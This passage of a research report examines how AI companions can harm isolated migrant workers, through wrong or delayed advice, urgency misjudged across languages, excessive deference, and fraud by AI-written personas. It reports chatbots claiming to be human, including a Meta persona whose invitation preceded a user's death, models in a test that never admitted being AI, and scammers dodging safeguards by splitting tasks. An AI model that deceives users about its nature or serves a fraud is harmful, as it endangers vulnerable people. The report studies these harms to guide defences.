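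Four women also used Sophia for purposes beyond emotional support, including practising English, coping with loneliness and resolving doubts about care. One was glad to have an app to ask because "If I ask the employer, she also don't know what to do". She still needed advice despite the ban on it. A rule that permits comfort but forbids medical guidance is hard to apply when a carer asks how to handle a confused old man who refuses to eat, because the carer is asking for both.

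The study did not assess whether Sophia's guidance was correct. One participant marvelled that a few of her own words could produce "a long long thing that is correct", but she may have had no way to check it. One session also cannot show whether the women would have come to rely on Sophia. Teng cautions that a different chatbot might have produced different experiences.

Seven people are too few to reveal uncommon harms. Even in a random sample of seven, a harm that affects one user in ten would not appear about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). This sample was not random. Researchers who recruit in public places cannot meet women whose employers never let them out, and these women probably have the most dangerous questions to ask.

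### Wrong advice, ill-fitting advice and delay

A companion can give wrong advice. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys examined chatbots' answers to legal problems drawn from American disputes and found incomplete, misleading and dangerous advice. On immigration, the chatbots gathered too little information about the user's situation and goals, then gave muddled accounts of how to obtain legal status, including missteps that would make migrants more visible to officials trying to deport them. The audit also found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gives far more legal advice than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, after Anthropic removed a restriction from its guidelines. Companions that run on newer models may therefore answer questions that earlier ones would have declined.

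Companies do not always require their chatbots to be accurate. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes an internal Meta document listing what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. One permitted answer was that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. According to the document, this answer was incorrect but allowed because no policy required accuracy.

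Generally sound advice can also fail because the law or services differ where the user lives. If Wati asks about unpaid wages in Banyumas dialect, Mbak Rini may explain how to complain to the labour office in Central Java. That would help her sister at home, but not Wati in Taipei. Cultural tailoring could make this error more likely, because the language and backstory that fit Wati's origins also point the model towards Indonesian law, hotlines and brands of medicine. To avoid this, the software has to treat her origin and her current location separately.

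Legal tools show the same problem in a simpler form. *LabourCrew* (2026) presents an assistant that uses the Bangladesh Labour Act to answer Bangla-speaking workers' questions. It suits a garment worker in Dhaka, but not a Bangladeshi builder in Singapore, who speaks the same language but works under different law. *LabourCrew* also warns that models trained mainly on English may handle Bangla legal text unevenly, particularly when an answer depends on several linked provisions.

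The order of steps matters too. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* cites a finding that migrants tend to group their questions by everyday topics such as banking or healthcare, while official advisers think in sequences, such as getting a residence permit before opening a bank account. If a companion answers each question separately, Wati may get correct answers but act on them in a harmful order. She might, for example, leave an abusive household before finding out how to do so without losing her permission to stay.

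A separate problem is that even accurate advice may delay someone from reaching a person who can act. A companion cannot examine Wati's back, help her lift the old man or make her employer pay. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) shows how long the wait for a person can be. In this field trial, 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan, the same kind of community health worker that Wadhwa and colleagues later studied, received a WhatsApp chatbot that used GPT-4 to answer from doctor-approved documents. When the chatbot found no answer there, it told the worker and forwarded her question to the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs. It sent a reply only after at least three of them agreed.

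Over 107 days, the chatbot could not answer 264 clinical questions. In 92.8 per cent of those cases, the worker never received an agreed answer from the nurses. When the nurses did agree, it took them 59 hours on average, and by then most workers had found the answer elsewhere. Replying "I don't know" protected workers from invented answers, but it did not put them in touch with anyone. They managed because they could consult handbooks, doctors and the nurses themselves. Wati would have nobody to ask if a companion with the same design gave her that reply.

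A quick answer can also cause delay. One ASHA accidentally swapped the vaccines of two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. She was relieved when the chatbot told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She said she did not ask nurses or doctors some questions, and other ASHAs described being scolded for not knowing basic facts. Ramjee and colleagues report no harm to the babies, but a supervisor who never hears about such a mistake cannot check on the children or prevent another one.

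### Urgency in different languages

A companion must recognise an emergency before it can direct a user to help, and its judgement may depend on the language of the message. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) used a language model to write 100 short descriptions of disasters and hazards, then machine-translated them into 29 languages. They had Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, rate the urgency of each version. For some scenarios, the ratings varied greatly between languages.

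| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not urgent |
| Rivers rising rapidly, shelters needed | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not urgent |
| Strong winds, minor damage possible | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not urgent | No rating |

For comparison, eight graduate students rated the scenarios in English and in their first languages (Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi). Their ratings were broadly consistent across languages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

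These scenarios are among the four on which the model's ratings differed most, so they illustrate the worst cases. The model was also poor at the task in English, where it rated a risk of minor wind damage as more urgent than rising rivers. Some of the variation came from translation. For example, the Chinese version of the gas leak describes a leak of "atmosphere", which would confuse a human reader. Wati would write her own message, so it would not contain errors from a translation program. Her companion would probably also use a far more capable model than the smallest version of Llama 3.2. The study therefore gives developers good reason to test how their companions judge urgency in every language they offer, but it is weak evidence of how often a current companion would misjudge it.

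Ticona and Anastasopoulos also tested four systems on translating public health text about COVID-19. The systems generally translated into English better than out of it. A service that relied on them might understand a worker's plea for help fairly well and then give her garbled instructions. Indonesian was among the languages they handled better, but the test included no Javanese dialect. The way people type can also matter. The paper cites research in which models judged the urgency of health messages less well when people wrote South Asian languages in Latin letters, as most of the women in the Lahore trial did.

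People in trouble often only hint at it. A carer who thinks it rude to burden others, for example, may write only that she is a little tired of everything. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) tested five models on about 2,000 messages related to mental health. Several models responded reliably to explicit statements of crisis, but all five handled indirect signals poorly, relied on stock replies and often misjudged the user's context.

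*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes a test of chatbot conduct that accounts for users who only hint at their distress. One AI plays a distressed person throughout a conversation, and a second AI scores the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 19 measures. In one script, a woman insists that she is only tired, but mentions that she has not eaten for three days and has given away her cat. The reported tests were all in Mexican Spanish and covered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

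The three models' average scores were within 0.74 points of each other, but when Chacón Sartori repeated the whole test five times, scores on individual measures sometimes changed sharply. Claude Opus 4.7 was the steadiest model overall, yet its score for directing the user to crisis services ranged from 2 to 10. Two women who sent the same kind of message could receive very different help, and so could one woman on two different nights. A developer who tests each emergency only once could easily miss this variation.

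The reported tests did not use the benchmark's English half, so they cannot show whether the models do worse in Spanish. They examined bare models, without the extra instructions and filters of a finished app. Five repetitions are few, and the scores come from an AI judge. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, which has developed its own emotional-support system, though that system was not among the three models tested.

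Under EMPATH, a companion should offer Mexican crisis lines to users who write in Mexican Spanish and the American 988 line to those who write in American English. This is sensible for people who live where their language suggests, but migrants often don't. A Mexican roofer in Texas who writes to a companion in Mexican Spanish needs an American number, preferably one that answers in Spanish. A test for migrant workers would have to vary language and location separately.

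### When users treat the AI as an authority

A wrong answer does less damage if the user doubts it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how people defer to AI, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", defined as an AI leading people towards false beliefs, judgements that do not reflect their values, or actions they would not otherwise choose. A model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

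Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates for the severe level:

| What the conversation showed | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| AI likely to distort the user's beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| User handing over moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| User handing over important personal decisions or actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User in acute crisis or otherwise extremely vulnerable | 1 in 300 |
| User strongly attached to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
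| User unable to function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| User submitting to the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

The last figure covers extreme submission, such as calling the AI "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions. Wati could take a dangerous dose without being this submissive, just by assuming that Mbak Rini knows about medicines. Mild deference, which in the study includes telling the AI that it is the expert on a subject, occurred in about 1 in 175 conversations. Such deference is often reasonable, as it is with a doctor, and becomes a safety problem only when the AI is wrong and nobody else checks.

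Rates were higher for the subjects that matter most here, with at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment in about 5 per cent of conversations on health and wellness and about 3 per cent of those on law and government. In conversations with that potential, signs of actual disempowerment became more common as people's deference increased. Such signs were rare overall. People appeared to have acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have taken actions they regretted in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues treat these as minimum figures because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

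People gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Those who appeared to act on a false belief still rated the conversations favourably, perhaps because they had not discovered the error. A companion's maker would therefore learn little about bad medical advice from users' ratings.

The study covered ordinary users of a general assistant, and the researchers could not tell whether these users were migrants or had anyone else to ask. Its rates are per conversation, so they do not measure how many people were affected. Someone who consults a companion every night would have many more occasions to defer to it than if she used an assistant for an occasional letter.

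The ASHABot study shows in more detail how such trust grows. Ramjee and colleagues interviewed 18 of the ASHAs after two months. Many had begun by asking questions they could already answer, and had sometimes checked other replies with nurses, doctors or handbooks. They checked less as the answers kept proving right. If the chatbot and a nurse disagreed, they were more inclined to believe the chatbot. Its welcome message had named the state health ministry as a partner, and some ASHAs had known nurses to be wrong.

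The ASHAs' trust in the chatbot had some basis, as two doctors had rated its accuracy at 94 and 85 per cent before the trial. The most active ASHA still rejected its advice to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, because she had learned to take them at night after food. Her nurse agreed with her, although the chatbot was right. Wati could come to trust Mbak Rini in the same way, but without the training that had warned the ASHAs about errors.

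### An invitation from an older-sister persona

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, set out to visit a woman in New York who was actually a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chatbot introduced itself on Facebook Messenger as the user's older sister and confidante. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Horwitz reconstructed the case from the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

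He first addressed Billie as a sister, but the chatbot began flirting, declared romantic feelings and proposed meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, it assured him that she was, then gave him a New York address and a door code. A notice above the conversation stated that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, beside the kind of blue tick Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

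His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. The police told the family they could not stop him. Hurrying through the dark to catch a train, he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Meta declined to comment on the death, and four months later a Reuters reporter found the persona still inviting users on dates.

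The exchange ran to only about a thousand words, so this harm did not require months of growing dependence. It did not depend on cultural tailoring either. Wongbandue was an American citizen who had come from Thailand decades before, and nothing in the report suggests that Meta had fitted Billie to Thai culture, though the persona did begin in a kinship role that it soon abandoned. Wongbandue's cognitive decline probably made him much easier to persuade than a healthy 26-year-old would be, and a single case cannot show how often such trips happen. But he had relatives there when he left who recognised the danger. If a persona sent Wati across the city to meet a friend or take up a false job offer, there might be nobody to notice that she had left.

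### When a companion helps and when it harms

These cases do not settle whether a worker is safer with a companion or without one. That depends on who would otherwise have answered her, and a simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

Added missed emergencies = N × u × d × (h − a)

- N is the number of users.
- u is the share who have an urgent problem in a given period.
- d is the share of those who ask the companion instead of their next-best source of help.
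- h is the share of emergencies that the next-best help would detect.
- a is the share that the companion detects.

The product of the first three terms is the number of emergencies that go to the companion. The companion misses a share 1 − a of these, and the next-best help would have missed 1 − h, so the difference is h − a.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers, 5 per cent have an urgent problem in a year, and 60 per cent of those 50 people, or 30, ask the companion for help. If the companion detects 70 per cent of emergencies, it misses nine. If the workers would otherwise have asked experienced friends who detect 90 per cent, the friends would have missed three, so the companion adds six missed emergencies. If their next-best help would have detected only half, it would have missed 15, so the companion reduces missed emergencies by six.

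Isolation lowers h, because an isolated worker has worse help to fall back on, and this favours the companion. It also raises d, because she asks the companion more often, and this increases whatever benefit or harm the companion causes. If d rises to 0.9, the companion prevents nine missed emergencies when h is 0.5 but adds nine when h is 0.9. The second case could arise where a good clinic or hotline exists but the worker does not know about it or is afraid to use it.

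The companion may also change h. Suppose friends initially detect 90 per cent of the group's 50 emergencies, so without a companion the group misses five. Over the next year the companion crowds out those friends, and the remaining help detects only half. The group now misses 19 emergencies, nine among the 30 who ask the companion and ten among the other 20. Under the formula, using the new value of h, the companion still prevents six misses, because without it the group would now miss 25. Yet the group misses 14 more than before the companion arrived. The evidence that companions crowd out friends is weak, but a fair evaluation would have to measure the help people had at the start.

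Detecting an emergency helps only if the person reaches help in time. If a fifth of the people whose emergencies the companion detects still reach help too late, the effective value of a falls from 0.7 to 0.56. With h at 0.5, the benefit shrinks from six prevented cases to about two. A companion that found an interpreter, placed the call and stayed on the line could therefore do more good than one that was slightly better at recognising symptoms.

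The formula leaves out false alarms, which could make a worker lose a day's pay or her employer's goodwill. It also treats all emergencies as equally serious. None of the studies above measured the rates in the formula among migrant workers, so the numbers show only how the answer depends on those rates.

### Ships, mines and other remote workplaces

None of these studies recruited seafarers, miners or oil-rig workers. The ASHAs come closest, since they work in villages some distance from the nurses who supervise them. But they live at home, speak the local language and see a doctor at monthly meetings, so their experience applies only loosely to a Filipino deckhand in the middle of the Pacific.

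A companion that runs on a company's servers stops working when the ship loses its internet connection. A developer could avoid this by putting a small model on the phone itself. Ticona and Anastasopoulos chose freely available models partly because organisations can run them locally where connections are unreliable. The unstable urgency ratings from those models are weak evidence about the best current models, but they may be more relevant to an offline companion at sea.

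Remote workers also differ from Wati because they often have someone nearby who can act. A deckhand with chest pain needs the officer in charge of medical care, who can usually consult a doctor ashore by radio or satellite. A miner who smells gas needs to raise the alarm and get out. In both cases, typing to a companion first delays the response.

But a worker may hide a symptom from a supervisor who could send him home without pay, much as the ASHAs hid basic questions from nurses who might scold them. The help is good but he avoids it, so both h and d in the formula are high, and a companion that merely reassures him adds the most missed emergencies. It would help him more by telling him to report the pain at once and helping him work out what to say.

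## How fraudsters use companion personas

Nobody gains when a companion misjudges a deckhand's chest pain. A fraudster does gain when an isolated worker trusts the wrong persona, and there are three routes to that trust:

- In the false-person route, a fraudster poses as a human friend or lover and has AI write some or all of the messages.
- In the fraudulent-companion route, a fraudster publishes an app or character whose conversations serve the fraud.
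- In the hijacked-companion route, a fraudster exploits a genuine companion through a stolen account, leaked chats or tampering with the software.

Researchers, reporters and AI companies have documented many cases of fake people. The evidence for fraudulent companions comes mainly from one large case. The danger from hijacked companions is still hypothetical. Such a fraud could begin with leaks like those described earlier, but none of them is known to have led to one.

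### How romance-baiting works

AI-written personas matter most in romance-baiting, a fraud in which a false friend or lover builds trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They avoid the common name "pig butchering" because it dehumanises victims. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 had low-level jobs, and most of these were human trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

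The insiders described a three-stage process, which Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message many people to find out who is lonely, responsive and likely to have money. Suppose Wati receives a message in Indonesian that seems meant for someone else. The sender apologises and says she is Sari, a carer in Kaohsiung. In the Line stage, Sari writes every day for weeks, asks after Wati's son and mentions that she paid for her parents' new roof with money from a trading app. In the Sinker stage, Wati puts $100 into the app, sees her balance grow and withdraws some of it. She then puts in her savings, and when she tries to get them back, the fraudsters invent one fee after another.

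Low-level workers handle the first two stages, the Hook and Line, and pass the victim to senior staff for the third. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages. Gressel and colleagues present this as the share of scam labour that AI could take over. The percentage comes from a single division, but insiders elsewhere described the same split between junior and senior work.

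From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. A few operations were testing ways for one worker to chat with several victims at once. No insider described an AI that ran the whole Line stage alone. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* similarly found that the groups the company banned were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it.

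Later cases involve more automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff manually used ChatGPT to write some messages and left others to an automated chatbot, a combination that OpenAI called unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian operation that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that one company may see only a small part of a fraud that runs across several services.

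Fraudsters can also fake a face on video. *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman admitted in October 2026 to a $9 million dating-app fraud that used AI-driven video. Their victims lived in 25 American states, Germany and Austria. If Wati asked Sari for a video call, it might therefore reassure her without proving that Sari was real.

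### A week with a human and an AI

The interviews could not establish whether AI is good at winning trust, so Gressel and colleagues tested this. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, and 22 finished the study. Those 14 women and eight men came from 12 countries, and all spoke English. They believed they were getting to know two people on WhatsApp, and texted each one for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days.

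One partner was a staff member at the university with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summaries. Extra software gave the agent a memory and made it text like a person. Both partners had similar personas, followed week-long plans based on scam playbooks, and kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless phone app.

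Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner, giving it a higher combined score on three trust questionnaires (*p* = 0.007). The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust and sense of connection, but the difference in perceived reliability was not statistically significant. About 46 per cent of participants (roughly ten people) installed the app the AI suggested, while 18 per cent (roughly four) installed the one the human suggested.

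Some participants briefly suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all decided it was human. One asked outright if it was an AI, accepted the denial and said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that people notice the signs of a machine but need a reason to take them seriously.

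The difference in installations is weaker evidence than the difference in trust. Ten people installed the app the AI recommended, and four installed the one the human recommended. Each person received both requests, so the result of the right test depends on how many installed both apps. An exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.03 if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and up to 0.18 if none did. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, each with its own pretext, and some participants may have found the productivity tool more useful.

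Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The researchers could not ethically ask for money, and they treat the installations as a sign of trust, not a forecast of financial losses.

The human partners were also a weak comparison. They chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, without the months of practice that real scam workers have or the threats that drive them. Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, so it may have done better partly because its replies were attentive and it was always available. That availability would matter to a carer who is free only at eleven at night. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI can do the Line stage well enough to be useful to criminals, but much weaker evidence that it does better than an experienced criminal.

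The participants were educated people in a study about online relationships. Gressel and colleagues expect isolated or less experienced users to be easier to deceive, which is plausible but untested. However, the participants had agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas most people ignore messages from strangers. The models used are also old now. Newer ones write better and keep track of longer conversations, but some have stronger safeguards.

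### Why safeguards miss a friendly conversation

The AI agent had instructions to pass as human, and the researchers tested whether models would follow such instructions when a suspicious user asked if they were human. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five plain questions, such as whether the model was a bot, asking each model each question 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

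They then tested three content filters, which are programs that screen messages for harmful material, on 250 week-long conversations covering the Hook and Line stages. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and specialists in romance-baiting reviewed 40 per cent of them for realism. The filters correctly detected none. OpenAI's filter flagged the most conversations, 18.8 per cent, but every flag from the three filters was a mistake about an innocent remark. One flagged an affectionate joke about being awkward as harassment.

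Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged 97.6 per cent of invented tax scams in the same test, because those conversations contained threats and demands for money. A false friend who asks about Wati's day says only what a real friend might say. The friendship conversations in the test ended before anyone mentioned an investment, so they show how the filters handled the weeks of preparation, but not whether they would have caught the theft. By the time a fraudster asks for money, though, the victim already trusts him, and a senior member of the scam operation may be writing the messages without AI.

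More recent models have done better in a test of the whole fraud. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, set AI agents to run romance scams in a simulated online world. They found that the safeguards of the leading commercial models held, and that very small models were not capable enough to run a scam alone. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run privately, complied and were capable enough. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that the researchers tested 19 models in 190 runs, and that in 21 runs, all with open models, the agent sent an email asking for a bank transfer.

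That is 11 per cent of runs, so a fully automated scam was possible but unreliable. The targets were fictional, and real people might not send money when asked. The refusals by commercial models are encouraging, but they may protect people less than they seem to, because a criminal can use the AI only for the friendly part of the conversation and have a person ask for the money. The model then receives no request that looks like fraud.

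### Dating apps full of AI personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude for AI personas on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, most or all of them in the United States. That is an average of at most about 94 messages per user.

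Users saw AI personas and real people in a single feed and could not tell them apart. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The real people were gig workers who made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which software could not do convincingly. They also selected replies that another AI model suggested. Messages used up an allowance, and users bought coins to refill it. The studio's software also generated fake likes and visitors to make the apps seem busy.

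Users paid for a person's attention and mostly received a chatbot, so the fraud needed no fake investment. This deception also distinguishes the network from a legitimate companion app that sells virtual gifts, since a customer of Mbak Rini's maker knows, or at least could know, what she is buying. A chatbot that claims to be human can do harm without a fraudster behind it, as the Big sis Billie case showed.

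Anthropic could see little wrong from the conversations alone, because the standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion or role-play character, and neither the false advertising nor the payments appeared in the conversations. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with Apple and Google.

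The case is well documented, but the evidence comes from one company's investigation of its own customer, and the personas pretended to be human. A fraudster could instead publish a companion that is openly presented as software. An imitation of Mbak Rini could chat honestly about homesickness for three months and then recommend a remittance service its publisher owns. Wati would have no false identity to uncover, and the companion's good earlier answers would give her a reason to trust the recommendation. The dating network shows that a small studio can run thousands of personas at once, but nobody there tried using openly artificial ones.

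### When someone hijacks a genuine companion

A thief who gets into Wati's account can read months of conversation and learn when her employer pays her, what she owes the agency and which relative she would send money to without asking questions. He could use this himself or sell it to someone running a fake persona. Sari would then not need the Hook stage to find out whether Wati was lonely, and could mention having a son the same age as Wati's before Wati had mentioned him. Leaked or resold chats would provide the same information about thousands of people at once.

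Tampering is potentially the most powerful of the three, because the fraudster would speak through a persona that the user already trusts. Someone who changed Mbak Rini's standing instructions could alter what she recommends to every user overnight. The privacy trial by Zhan and colleagues and the open Bondu control panel make the danger credible, but no case has been confirmed, so its frequency is unknown. A victim would also struggle to recognise the tampering, because she would remember only bad advice from Mbak Rini.

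### What translation and cultural fluency change

Language barriers once protected many people from foreign fraudsters. Wati would delete a message in Chinese or clumsy English, so a syndicate that wanted to reach her needed a worker who wrote natural Indonesian. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT now lets workers write like native speakers of Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. It also adjusts the tone, for example to sound like an upper-class professional. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) also lists translation among the ways that networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT.

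*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an investigation for the Associated Press, describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked Indian worker whose first language is Malayalam, played a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella from a compound in Myanmar. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, using software built on American companies' AI models. Few human teams could write in the languages of all his targets, who included a tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a dairy farmer in Georgia and a student in Indonesia.

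Regional dialects may still offer some protection. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether someone could misuse the open Swiss model of the same name, trained on text in more than 1,800 languages, to write disinformation in little-used languages. In the rarest languages and dialects tested, the text still contained enough flaws for human readers to spot. The test covered only one model's disinformation, not friendly chat, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

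A fraudster can also avoid the problem by having Sari write in standard Indonesian, which Wati reads, instead of the Banyumas dialect. Sari can easily blame a few odd phrases on many years abroad. The experiments on dialect found little sign that familiar speech makes people more trusting. Translation is dangerous mainly because it lets fraudsters reach people whose language they do not speak and removes the bad grammar that many people have learned to treat as a warning.

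Cultural knowledge may help fraudsters more than dialect does. A fraudster can have the persona ask for money at the end of the fasting month, when families expect it, or use details of how recruitment debts work to offer help with the problem that keeps Wati awake. If she hesitates, the persona might tell her that a good daughter would not leave her parents with a leaking roof. No experiment has measured how much this adds to a fraudster's success, and syndicates exploited family duty long before they had AI.

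### Who is worth defrauding

Romance-baiting takes weeks of work for each victim, so syndicates have had to choose. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Poverty has therefore given people some protection, because defrauding them costs more than it brings in. A simple formula shows what happens when the conversation becomes cheap:

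Expected profit per target = *p* × *L* − *c*

- *p* is the share of targets who end up paying.
- *L* is the average loss of those who pay.
- *c* is the cost of working on one target, whether or not that person pays.

Suppose 1 per cent of a fraud syndicate's targets lose $2,000 each, which brings in an average of $20 per target. The syndicate would lose $30 per target if it used human labour costing $50 per target, but make $18 if it used AI costing $2.

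AI probably doesn't do all the work, since syndicates give the Sinker stage to their best staff. If one target in 20 reaches that stage, and each of those takes $60 of a specialist's time, the average cost per target rises by $3 to $5.

| Who does the work | Cost per target | Profit if victims lose $2,000 | Profit if victims lose $800 | Smallest average loss that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
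| People throughout | $50 | −$30 | −$42 | $5,000 |
| AI for the conversation, a specialist for the theft | $5 | $15 | $3 | $500 |
| AI throughout | $2 | $18 | $6 | $200 |

In this example, a syndicate that relies on human labour would not profit from targeting anyone likely to lose less than $5,000. If it uses AI and a specialist instead, it can profit from people who have $800, which might be all that a carer has saved in her first year abroad. Losing that $800 could hurt her more than losing $5,000 would hurt a retired dentist, particularly if she still owes money to a recruiter.

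Speakers of small languages have had similar protection because preparing to work in any language has a fixed cost. For example, if finding and training a team of dialect speakers costs $20,000, this adds 20 cents per target when the team can reach 100,000 people. When it can reach only 1,000, it adds $20 per target, which wipes out the entire income. If AI cuts the preparation cost to $500, it adds only 50 cents per target in the smaller group, which makes that group worth targeting.

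The numbers in this example are invented, and the real ones are disputed. In Gressel and colleagues' interviews, insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than commercial AI models, and that this was the main obstacle to full automation. But *Cheap Date?* estimates that medium-sized open models would cut the cost of a scam by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. Both could be right, because the insiders were describing commercial services in 2024 and 2025, while the newer estimate is for models that criminals can run themselves. A 90 per cent cut would reduce the $50 in the example to $5.

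Cheap messages could also make the fraud less effective. If thousands of fake Saris write to Indonesian carers, the carers will warn each other and a smaller share will pay. If 0.1 per cent of targets lose $2,000 each, the fraudster takes in an average of $2 per target, just enough to cover the cheapest AI. But isolated workers are the last to hear such warnings. Some poor people will also be unable to send money because they have no bank account or no way to buy cryptocurrency.

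Evidence that fraudsters have already moved to poorer victims is suggestive at best. Koorimannil's list of farmers, students and tailors fits the prediction, but it does not include their savings or how many of them paid. American figures mostly describe richer people. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* (September 2026), which includes an interview with the head of the FBI's Salt Lake City office, reports that losses to romance scams in the United States rose by 38 per cent in a year. That rise cannot be attributed to AI alone, and reported losses leave out victims who are afraid to go to the police, as workers with irregular permits may be.

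### Migrants as victims and as forced labour

Fake recruiters befriend their targets slowly, as romance scammers do, but offer a job. Suppose Wati's contract is ending, and a woman from the next district whom she met online tells her about an office job in Thailand at twice the pay. The woman answers Wati's questions about the dormitory and the prayer room, and sends greetings to her mother. In the milder version, Wati pays for a visa and a medical test, and the woman disappears. In the worse version, Wati makes the journey and ends up in a scam compound.

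Migrant workers often leave for a job with a stranger's help, which makes the fraud hard to recognise. Wati reached Taipei by trusting an agency she could not inspect, and she expects to pay fees before she earns anything. A genuine companion with access to the official register of recruiters and information on the usual signs of trafficking could help her, and it might be her only source of a second opinion.

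OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* includes a likely task scam from Cambodia. Task scammers offer money for simple online chores, then demand payments before workers can collect their supposed earnings. The report shows that fraudsters use AI to approach people looking for work, but the claim that traffickers use AI companions to fill their compounds remains an inference from how cheap and fluent the personas have become.

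Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. The UN Human Rights Office estimated in 2023 that scam operations might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. Many arrived through false job offers. Survivors said they were kept in debt by charges for food, other basics and, in one man's case, breathing the sea air. They also described threats of violence for missing quotas.

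Koorimannil told Kinetz that supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks and that he had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles. "Everyone is a robot there," he said. The person operating a fake companion profile may therefore be a migrant worker whom a fake recruiter had deceived.

AI could reduce this forced labour or make it more profitable. If software took over the Hook and Line stages, syndicates would need far fewer captives and would be harder for the police to raid. For now, the insiders' accounts and Koorimannil's suggest that AI multiplies what each captive can do. A worker who can handle 100 conversations is worth more to a syndicate than one who can handle five. With AI translation, traffickers also no longer need captives who speak the victims' language, so they can take anyone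 who can read a screen.

### Grooming of children

In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child, usually sexually. As in romance-baiting, the adult looks for someone lonely, becomes a special friend and encourages secrets. An adult could use any of the three routes to do this: using AI to write convincingly as a 12-year-old, publishing a friendly character that attracts children, or exploiting what a child has told a real AI companion.

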